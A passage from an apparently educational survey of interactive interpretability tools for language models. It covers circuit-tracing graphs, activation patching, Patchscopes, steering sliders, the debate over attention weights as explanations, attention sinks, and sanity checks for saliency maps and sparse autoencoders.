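Neuronpedia's circuit tracer lets visitors make these graphs without writing code. They type a prompt, click a button and get a graph in a few seconds, according to Lin. Clicking a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it, the nodes it contributes to, and its example texts. Hanna and colleagues list two models that visitors can trace, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Both are small enough to trace quickly.

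One of the site's published graphs shows how Gemma-2-2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, but the prompt never mentions Texas. In the graph, six features at the token "Dallas", in layers from 4 to 20, form a group called "Texas". The words "capital" and "state" have their own groups. At the final "is", another four features form a group for capital cities. Hanna and colleagues take the graph as a sign that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

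One member of the capital-city group is feature 5943 in layer 21, the same layer and number as the feature that Lin's method labels "cities". A visitor who reads only the automatic label would miss that the feature pushes the output towards a capital on this prompt. Reading the example texts and the edges takes longer but gives a better idea of what the feature does.

The Jacobian lens can also reveal an unstated step like this one, but the graph shows where the step came from and what it led to. To test the graph, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for Oakland and found features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original value.

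| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| "Sacramento" | not in the top five | 0.303 |

This is strong evidence that the features can control which capital the model names, but weaker evidence about what they do in an ordinary run, because the changes were so large.

Graphs can also show a method that a list of words would not reveal. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path works out that the last digit is 5, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the team reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself for the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The graph predicted that only the last digit would change,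 but it didn't fully predict the new digit.

### What the graphs leave out

The biggest gap is that the method doesn't explain attention. It freezes the attention weights, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why. In the graph for the acronym example, "National" has hardly any influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph can't show.

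Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features, drawn as triangles. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features that led the model to attend from one position to another. The technique comes from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University. It makes an already crowded graph more complicated.

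Another problem is error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what influenced them. Hanna and colleagues warn that if a large share of the influence starts at error nodes, the graph may miss an important mechanism. A teacher should check that share before choosing an example, since the named features may account for only part of the prediction.

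The replacement model may also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model, and report that the results are generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) cautiously describes the graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal" the model's steps.

Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine several graphs into an account of a whole task. The Dallas graph shows a student how Gemma-2-2B probably handled that sentence. The student could make a few more graphs to start finding out whether the model handles every question about capitals this way.

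### Tracing the model's own parts

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) also draws a graph of the paths behind a prediction. The graph's nodes are the model's own states, and the connections are the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. This doesn't require training a second network, so there is no transcoder error to account for.

The program starts at the predicted token and works backwards, keeping only the connections whose contribution to the state they feed into is above a threshold. Visitors can adjust the threshold to show more or fewer connections. Tufanov and colleagues say the method is about 100 times faster than the usual alternative, which changes parts of the model and measures the effect on the output.

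Clicking on a line shows which attention head contributed most to it. The page displays that head's attention weights next to a map of its contributions, because a large weight doesn't always mean a large influence. Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most at that step. Other tools often list the neurons with the highest activations, some of which may have made little difference. The page can also list the tokens that any of these parts promotes and suppresses.

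In one example, OPT-125m, a small open model, has to fill in the year a war ended, given that it began in 1732. The graph leads to the feed-forward block in layer 10, which promotes numbers greater than 32. A learner can see that the block mattered and what it contributed. The result makes sense because a war can't end before it begins.

Heads and neurons can each have several functions, so a list of promoted tokens may describe a part well on one prompt and poorly on the next. Features were meant to solve this problem. The tool can show that a block mattered at "Dallas", but it has no node called "Texas" unless the word appears in a token list.

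A feature page with a live test is the best introduction to this approach for a beginner, because the learner only has to check one label against their own sentences. Either kind of graph takes much more work to understand, so a class would do better with a published example that a teacher has already simplified than with a new graph of several hundred nodes.

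## The case for letting learners change the model's state

A grid of words or a list of features describes what a state contains, but the model may not use all of it. To find out what it uses, someone has to change the state and see whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens around this idea, partly because students in their workshop asked for it. One student called the logit lens "only a partial view", and several described, unprompted, a test of whether the model uses what the lens shows.

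Browser tools offer two ways to change a model's state. Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's states while it writes.

### Three runs of the model

Patching needs two similar prompts that lead to different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The prompt that supplies the state is the source, and the prompt that receives it is the target. With h(l, i) for the state after layer l at position i, the procedure is:

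1. Run the source prompt and save h_source(l, i).
2. Run the target prompt and note its answer.
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace one state partway through: h_target(l, i) ← h_source(l, i). The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

If the third run gives the source's answer, the copied state was enough to change the outcome.

### From Rome to Paris

In PatchLens, each prompt has its own grid, and the visitor patches by dragging a cell from the source grid onto the target grid at the same layer. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The last token of "Colosseum" is "um", at input position 5. The visitor drags the layer-20 state at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt onto "um". A third grid appears, and its last cell contains "Paris".

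Position 5 is a sensible place to try, because "um" is the first position with access to the whole name.

Because of the causal mask, the patch can affect only the later layers at "um" and at the five positions after it, which is 360 of the grid's 800 cells (60 layers times 6 positions). In PatchLens, the inserted state is blue, the cells that changed are purple, and the cells the patch can't affect are pink. The model answers "Paris" even though the pink cells still hold states from the Colosseum prompt and later positions can still attend to many of them.

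### What one patch establishes

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the copied state was enough to produce "Paris" in this context. They add that the patch doesn't show that the model stores the fact only there, or that the same site matters for another pair of prompts. Patching neighbouring layers may well give the same result, since each layer only adds to the state before it.

They also say, with too much confidence, that a patch like this shows the output depended on the words the visitor read in the cell. The drag copies all 8,192 numbers in the state, not just the part the lens translates as "France" and "Paris". The later layers might have used only the identity of the tower and computed the city from that. Swapping the direction for a single word, as visitors can do on Neuronpedia's Jacobian lens page, tests more directly whether that word matters.

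For some patches, the outcome follows from the architecture. A teacher can use these to show which results are informative.

| Patched state | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The", any layer | "Rome" | Both prompts start with "The", so the two states are identical |
| "um", layer 80 | "Rome" | No later layer uses this state |
| "of", layer 80 | "Paris" | The model computes its answer directly from this state |
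| "um", layer 20 | "Paris" | Only the experiment could tell |

### When the answer doesn't change

Suppose a visitor patches another site and the answer is still "Rome". This tells a researcher something. The relevant information may be at a different site, or at several sites at once, so that replacing one copy leaves the others in use. The patch may also have had an effect that was too small to change the top word. Researchers therefore measure the gap between the two logits, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and calculate

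recovery = (gap in patched run − gap in target run) / (gap in source run − gap in target run)

For example, if the gap is 4 in the source run and −3 in the target run, a patch that moves the target run's gap to −0.5 has a recovery of 2.5/7, or 0.36, but leaves "Rome" as the top answer. A patch that moves the gap to 2.6 has a recovery of 0.8 and changes the answer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend this measure over the probability of the right answer, which can miss parts of the model that work against that answer. In the target run, the probability of "Paris" is already close to zero, so such parts can hardly lower it further.

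A beginner who sees "Rome" again can't tell a real result from a badly chosen prompt or a failed drag. One participant in the 61-person trial of PatchLens spent a long time on the drag and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work". Lincroft and colleagues address this with guided activities that use prompt pairs tested in advance. Showing the logit gap beside the answer would also help, because visitors could see that the patch had an effect even when the answer stays the same.

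### Why researchers repeat the patch hundreds of times

To find where the information is, researchers patch each layer at each position in turn. For the Colosseum prompt, that means 800 patched runs. They then repeat the sweep on other pairs of prompts, because one pair may be unusual. Zhang and Nanda built a set of 145 pairs of factual prompts. If every prompt had ten tokens, a full sweep of an 80-layer model on that set would take 116,000 runs.

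Even a sweep's results can depend on how the researcher sets it up. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward steps of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, five layers at a time. When they disrupted the target prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was much weaker when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They suspect that noise disturbs the model's normal workings, so they recommend replacing the subject, as PatchLens visitors do.

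*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists further evidence that would strengthen a claim: removing the state should destroy the behaviour, the effect should carry over to new prompts, and patching unrelated states should do nothing. A PatchLens visitor can check other landmarks and unrelated cells by hand. But the tool patches only one site at a time, so visitors can't test whether two sites hold copies of the same information. Lincroft and colleagues turned down requests to allow patching at several sites because they thought it would make the idea harder to grasp.

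### Google's fixed examples

*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier interactive page, presents three case studies of a method called Patchscopes. Its experiments are already chosen, so readers don't run into ones that fail. They can explore different layers and examples but can't enter their own prompts.

Patchscopes copies a state into an inspection prompt written to make the model describe it. In one example, the state comes from the word "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales", in a model with 40 layers. The inspection prompt lists entries such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ends with a placeholder, x. The program puts the state from "Wales" in place of x at the first layer, and the model continues with a description. Hussein and colleagues repeat this with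 the state from every layer and have another language model compare the descriptions with Wikipedia. The model being inspected usually identifies the person or place within the first 20 layers.

The general form is

h_inspection(l*, i*) ← f(h_source(l, i))

The two layers can differ, and f can convert the state before the program inserts it. The two prompts can also run on different models. *Patchscopes* (2024), the research paper behind the page, proposes using a more capable model to explain the states of a smaller one.

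In another case study, the program puts the state for "Spain" into a prompt about a country's largest city, and the model writes "Madrid". This translates the state into words more than it tests what the model relies on. The model could have looked up Madrid during the second run, so the result shows that the state identifies Spain but not that it contains Madrid. The scoring is also generous, since a patch counts as correct if the answer appears in any of the first 20 outputs for any target layer.

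The last case study does change an answer. Some models can name sushi's country of origin and Japan's largest city but fail when asked for "the largest city in sushi's country of origin". Copying a state from the end of such a question back to an earlier token can correct the answer. A grid shows which combinations of layers work. Hussein and colleagues say these findings are "by no means conclusive".

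The fixed examples help in a first lesson because the reader always gets a result with an explanation. But a reader who wonders whether the method would work on a less famous princess can't try it.

### Steering with a slider

Steering needs only one prompt. At a chosen layer, the program changes the state at each position:

steered state = state + strength × direction

The direction can be a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's 2024 public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was online for 24 hours, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the model's weights are not public. Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* offers a similar chat with an open-weight Llama model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge.

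Visitors can choose the feature themselves on the page described in Neuronpedia's *Steering*. They search for a feature by its label and set its strength with a slider. A negative strength pushes the model away from the feature. When they send a message, the ordinary reply appears on the left and the steered reply on the right. Setting the temperature to 0 helps, because otherwise the two replies could differ by chance.

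Google PAIR puts a similar control at the end of its explainer on features and asks readers what happens when they change the strength. Google DeepMind's introduction for beginners, *Gemma Scope* (2024), also includes steering.

Moving the slider shows learners that a direction can have a gradual effect. At low strength the reply may hardly change, then the topic starts to appear, and eventually the text breaks down. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) notes that high strengths can reduce text quality. One likely reason is that each layer works on a rescaled copy of the state. Suppose two texts produce the states (1, 3) and (1, −3), the direction is (1, 0), and the model divides each state by its root mean square. Adding a large multiple of the direction brings both rescaled states close to (1.41, 0), which removes most of the difference between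 the two texts.

| Strength | First text, rescaled | Second text, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.45, −1.34) |
| 2 | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, −1.00) |
| 8 | (1.34, 0.45) | (1.34, −0.45) |
| 50 | (1.41, 0.08) | (1.41, −0.08) |

At a strength of 50, the next layer gets almost the same numbers for both texts, so the model can barely distinguish them and can't write a sensible continuation of either.

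Besides adding the direction, Neuronpedia lets users multiply the part of the state that lies along it or limit that part to a maximum. For a state of (3, 1), a direction of (1, 0) and a strength of 2, adding gives (5, 1), multiplying gives (6, 1) and capping gives (2, 1). Capping keeps the state from going past the chosen limit along the direction, so it suits a lesson on restraining a trait better than one on producing it.

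*NLA v3*, the page that describes a Qwen model's states in sentences, has a slider that adds traits such as sycophancy, with strength measured relative to the length of the state vector. According to *NLA v3*, the trait typically enters the description at about 0.3, reaches the first line by 1 and dominates past 2. But the page changes only the state that the describing model receives. The original model doesn't continue its text from the altered state, so a visitor learns how the description changes but can't tell which information in the state the original model uses.

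Ordinary steering is an indirect test of what the model relies on. If adding a bridge direction to the model's state makes it write about bridges, the direction can produce that topic, but the model may not have used it in its normal reply. A better test is to find a prompt where the direction is already active, reduce it, and see whether the reply changes.

### How reliable steering is

A single reply can mislead a learner about what a direction does. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 multiple-choice datasets about assistants' behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, they calculated the direction as the average difference between the model's states on answers that showed the behaviour and on answers that didn't. They added this direction at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-chat and measured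 the change in the logit gap between the two answers to each question.

On average, steering moved the gap in the intended direction, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Steering worked better when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. If two examples gave differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2), their average would be (1, 1), which matches neither. A slider would still move smoothly along that average, and the visitor could not tell from the page that it was a poor summary.

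The model in this test dates from 2023 and the questions were multiple choice, so the failure rate may be different for free conversation with a newer model. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites more recent work with similar concerns, including a finding that whether steering works can depend on which activations the researcher uses to build the direction. It also discusses what would justify attributing a change to the direction's label. One of its comparisons uses a direction built in the same way but with randomised signs.

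A class could do a simpler version of this check. Neuronpedia lets signed-in visitors add their own directions, so students could compare a labelled feature with a random direction of the same length and strength. If both change the replies equally often, the label doesn't explain the effect. Students should try at least ten questions, since steering fails on some and they could easily pick only those if they tried one or two.

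### States the model wouldn't reach by itself

A more basic objection is that patching and steering experiments both rely on the assumption that the altered state is realistic for the model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that three common methods often produce states outside the range that ordinary text produces.

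Changing part of a model's state can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. PatchLens copies whole states, so it inserts only states that the model produced. The combination is still unnatural, because a state about the Eiffel Tower now follows the first three tokens of "Colosseum". Multiplying features by large numbers is riskier. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15, and the test of the Dallas graph multiplied some by 10.

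An unnatural state could produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. Suppose a neuron responds only when some value exceeds 5, but in ordinary text that value never exceeds 4. Raising the value to 9 switches the neuron on, and if the neuron happens to promote the expected answer, "Paris", the experiment appears to confirm the hypothesis.

Some unnatural changes are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute, and whether a change is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues therefore don't conclude that such experiments are invalid.

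Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied how often the harmful kind occurs. They planted hidden pathways in four models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to check whether a successful experiment still worked. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the changed states that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary states than those that succeeded normally. A teaching tool therefore couldn't reliably warn visitors by measuring how unusual a state is.

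Liu and Chen's test forces later neurons back into their ordinary ranges and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. It worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful experiments showed signs of the problem, which is reassuring, although the test could have missed unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but those experiments used an automated search that they had deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to carry the answer. Dragging a single whole state between two similar prompts is much less extreme.

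Another response is to steer along a path that stays within the natural range. The interpretability company Goodfire has an interactive page where visitors use a slider to move a model's state from Monday to Friday. The page compares a straight path with one that follows the shape of the states for the days, and shows how much probability the model gives to words that aren't days. In the circle example, the halfway point on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. If the natural states lay only on the edge of the circle, that point would be unnatural, but a path that curved along the edge would stay within the natural range.

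Few beginners will have a map of the model's natural states. They can reduce the risk by patching whole states between prompts that differ in one name, and by steering at the lowest strength that visibly changes the reply.

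## Whether the display shows what the model uses

A visitor who patches or steers a model at least changes something and sees the result. With the other displays, the visitor has to trust that the picture is faithful, meaning that it shows something the model relied on to produce its output. A picture can be unfaithful even if every number in it is correct.

Four questions help to tell whether a display shows what the model uses. Would the output change if the displayed values were changed inside the model? Would an untrained model give a similar picture? Does the pattern hold on other texts? How much of the impression comes from the way the picture is drawn?

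### Whether different attention weights give a different answer

Research on the first question has focused mostly on attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common practice of explaining an answer by highlighting the words with the largest weights. They mainly used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Their LSTMs read the text in both directions and built a state for each word. A single attention layer then mixed the states, and a classifier turned the mixture into an answer.

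Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how sensitive the output is to the word and how much deleting it changes the output. They compared how these measures ranked the words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average correlation between attention and sensitivity was 0.37. On a task of telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball, it was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. A simpler model, which built each word's state without using the neighbouring words, reached at least 0.65 on both tasks.

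They also reasoned that different weights should lead to a different answer. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times, then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the altered weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. But when a model had concluded from a hospital record that the patient had diabetes, changing the weights often did change the answer, probably because the answer depended on a few telling words.

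Jain and Wallace suspect that the word states cause the problem, because each one can contain information from the whole text. The state at "was" may already reflect "waste" before the attention layer mixes them. If either state alone would lower the score by 4, any mixture of the two would as well, so the weights make no difference.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights that a researcher sets by hand for each text might never come from a trained model. The film reviews in this data average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so many different mixtures of tokens are bound to give the same result.

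"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention, by training models that gave every word equal weight. On a task of telling business news from world news, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the attention weights of a model trained on that task therefore proves little, because the model barely needs them. On the diabetes records, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

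Next, they trained complete models to give the same answers as an ordinary one while using weights as different as possible. They succeeded, although the weights were less extreme than the ones inserted by hand. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a much simpler classifier that processes each word separately, without context. The table shows its scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
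|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped the most, so they contain information about which words matter. On a third task, about types of anaemia, the weights from the model trained to differ worked just as well, but they had also stayed closer to the originals than on the other tasks.

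The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one. They defend attention as a plausible explanation, but accept that the alternative weights should worry anyone who treats it as the only faithful one. A visitor to a web page can therefore reasonably take a large weight as a hint about where to look, but it is poor evidence of why the model chose a word.

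Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models to give the same answers with different attention weights, both on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method didn't work on these tasks, so the original result may depend partly on using easy tasks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

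It is also unclear how far the early results apply to GPT-2 or Llama. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of these studies used classifiers. It proposes a more direct test for models that write text, in which researchers shift the attention, confirm that it moved, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a wider move from looking at attention heads to changing them.

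*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) provides the best recent evidence for the defenders of attention weights. Its method learns how much to count each head's weights to predict what would happen if part of the input were missing. It did about as well as methods that need far more computation, so attention weights, taken together, can reveal a good deal about what the output depends on. But a page that draws one head, or a plain average of all heads, leaves out how much each head counts, which the method had to learn.

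Other displays have passed this test in selected cases. Swapping one word's direction for another's in the Jacobian lens often changed the model's answer to a two-step question, and replacing Texas features with California ones changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Researchers have not checked most of the words and labels shown on public pages.

### Why the first word gets so much weight

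An attention display will often show most of the weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the first token's share at 20% to 50% in some cases, even when that token is a meaningless marker for the start of the text.

The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, even when no token is useful. A head that detects repeated names, for example, has none to detect in most sentences, so during training it learns to put its weight on a token that is always available and does little harm.

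The first token suits this role because of the causal mask. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later position can attend to the first token, but no other token affects its state. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink to a two-block section of the network and concludes that it arises from the structure of causal attention and doesn't depend on meaning. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) likewise traces the effect to one circuit in GPT-2, the model family that *Transformer Explainer* uses.

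Sinks also vary in strength between heads. *Surgery* (2026) reports a weak sink in the first head of layer 1 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a strong one in the first head of layer 32. A visitor who pages through the heads may therefore conclude that the first word becomes more important to the model in later layers.

A large weight can have a tiny effect, because a head multiplies each weight by a list of values before adding anything to the residual stream. This example uses invented numbers for the first three tokens of the Mary prompt.

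| | "When" | "Mary" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Length of the value list | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| Weight × length | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

"When" has by far the largest weight and the smallest contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found a similar gap between weight and contribution in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to special marker tokens, but these contributed little once the length of the vectors was taken into account. A page could offer this correction as an option, much as the LM Transparency Tool shows a map of contributions next to the weights.

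*BOS Summary* (2026) describes the view that sinks let a head do nothing, but also cites recent analysis suggesting that they carry global information that affects the output. When the sink is the first token of a prompt, the model would have to compute any such information from that token alone, because the causal mask hides the rest of the prompt from the first position.

Visitors can check for a sink by typing an unrelated word at the start of the prompt. If most of the weight moves to the new first word, the model was responding to the word's position, not its meaning.

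### Whether an untrained model gives a similar picture

If a picture looks much the same for a trained model and one with random weights, it can't be showing what the model learned in training. This test comes from research on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or in stages, and compared the pictures before and after.

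Their simplest illustration is a function with two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

An explanation based on sensitivity consists of the two weights. If training produced weights of 3 and 0.1, the explanation shows that the first input matters more. Random weights of −1 and 2 would give a very different explanation, as they should. A method that only traced the outlines in an image would give the same picture for the trained network and the random one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes this point with edge detectors, whose output can look coherent even though it is unrelated to the model's decision.

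According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues observed that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave pictures that didn't depend on the model's parameters.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome also depends on the images. If each image contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. When the researchers built images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, guided backpropagation passed the test. A failed test therefore shows that a method's maps can't be trusted on that kind of input, but it doesn't show that the method never works.

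Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several untrained versions of each. One was the model before any training. In another, they replaced every parameter with random noise of the same average size and spread as the original parameters. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they examined.

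For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a label for each feature. To score a label, a program highlighted tokens in several texts, sometimes where the feature was active and sometimes where it wasn't. The Llama model then used the label to judge which highlights were correct.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which the same word got a different random embedding each time it appeared, and the scores were close to chance. This suggests that the untrained models did so well because a random network still turns the same token into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can then find a direction for "papers" or "tasks" even if the model has learned nothing.

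Their examples show how convincing the results can look. In one fully randomised model, the labelling model described a feature in layer 20 as being about people or entities with authority over something. The feature's strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It was simply responding to the token "Stark", and the idea of authority came from the labelling model.

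The scores did not reflect one difference between the trained and untrained models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many tokens and still matched their labels. In the untrained models, features remained limited to one or a few tokens.

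Other evidence supports the defenders. An earlier study of one-layer transformers found that label scores distinguished trained models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a good average label score isn't enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned something useful from a trained model, but they say explicitly that it doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing useful.

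Visitors can use this to sort the features on a page. The GPT-2 feature that mostly promotes "axis" and "axes" might well have a counterpart in an untrained model. The group of Texas features that is active at the token "Dallas" is much less likely to have one, because a random network would connect Dallas with Texas only by chance.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder, for example by freezing its feature directions at random values or letting them move only a little from a random start. They tested this mainly on Gemma-2-2B.

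| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters for steering pages. If partly random features work as well as trained ones for targeted edits, a slider that changes the output as expected doesn't prove that the model has a natural feature at that point.

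These numbers don't show that completely random features match trained ones. In the version whose directions could move a little, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. That still leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction of length 1 can meet the condition with a random part of length 0.8 and a learned part of length 0.6 at right angles to it.

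Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. In their more realistic setting, three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth type recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can find true features, but visitors can't tell much from a page's reconstruction score about whether it did.

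The other displays raise fewer problems. A diagram of GPT-2's parts would look the same for an untrained copy, but it is meant to show only the architecture. A grid of words from an untrained model would contain arbitrary words, including in its last column, so a visitor would notice at once that something was wrong.

### Whether a pattern holds on other text

A display of a single prompt can be right about that prompt and still mislead readers about what a part of the model does in general. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for checking this with attention heads. The tool collects a head's patterns over a large body of varied text and sorts the examples by their strongest weights. Users can then see which tokens the head usually connects, or plot its activations to see whether they form separate groups.

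Luger and colleagues studied four heads in detail in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that a head's behaviour on varied text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One early head was already known to track the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the two parts of a split word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of a year, such as "1" and "776". The researchers still missed that the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, until they tried every year in a fixed prompt.

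Another head shows how hard it can be to interpret one line in an attention diagram. The tokens it connected most strongly were mainly places, with some people and sports teams. The examples contradicted the obvious guess that it linked things that belong together. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

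Luger and colleagues then wrote sentences with one item that didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They tested this on 185 sentences that each claimed five cities were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

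The head's query and key matrices produce this pattern. Before they transform the states, those for a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.17. Afterwards the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A negative similarity lowers the attention score, so the head gives little weight to the country's own cities and most of it to the city outside the country.

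A visitor who had seen only these sentences would conclude that the head finds the odd one out. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved only places from the same region. In one text, the head's attention weight from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", was 0.87. A beginner would reasonably take that line for noise.

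The text was about a trip to Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. They found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had added features for Zambia to the state at "a". The later head was responding to those features, not to the word "a" shown on the screen.

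After the first few layers, the state at a position can contain information from anywhere earlier in the text, but an attention diagram still labels the position with its original word. Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in LSTMs.

A head that responds to varied text may still do a single job. Researchers had found a third head while studying how the model answers multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head repeats content the model has marked as relevant, and that choosing an answer is a special case of this. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples.

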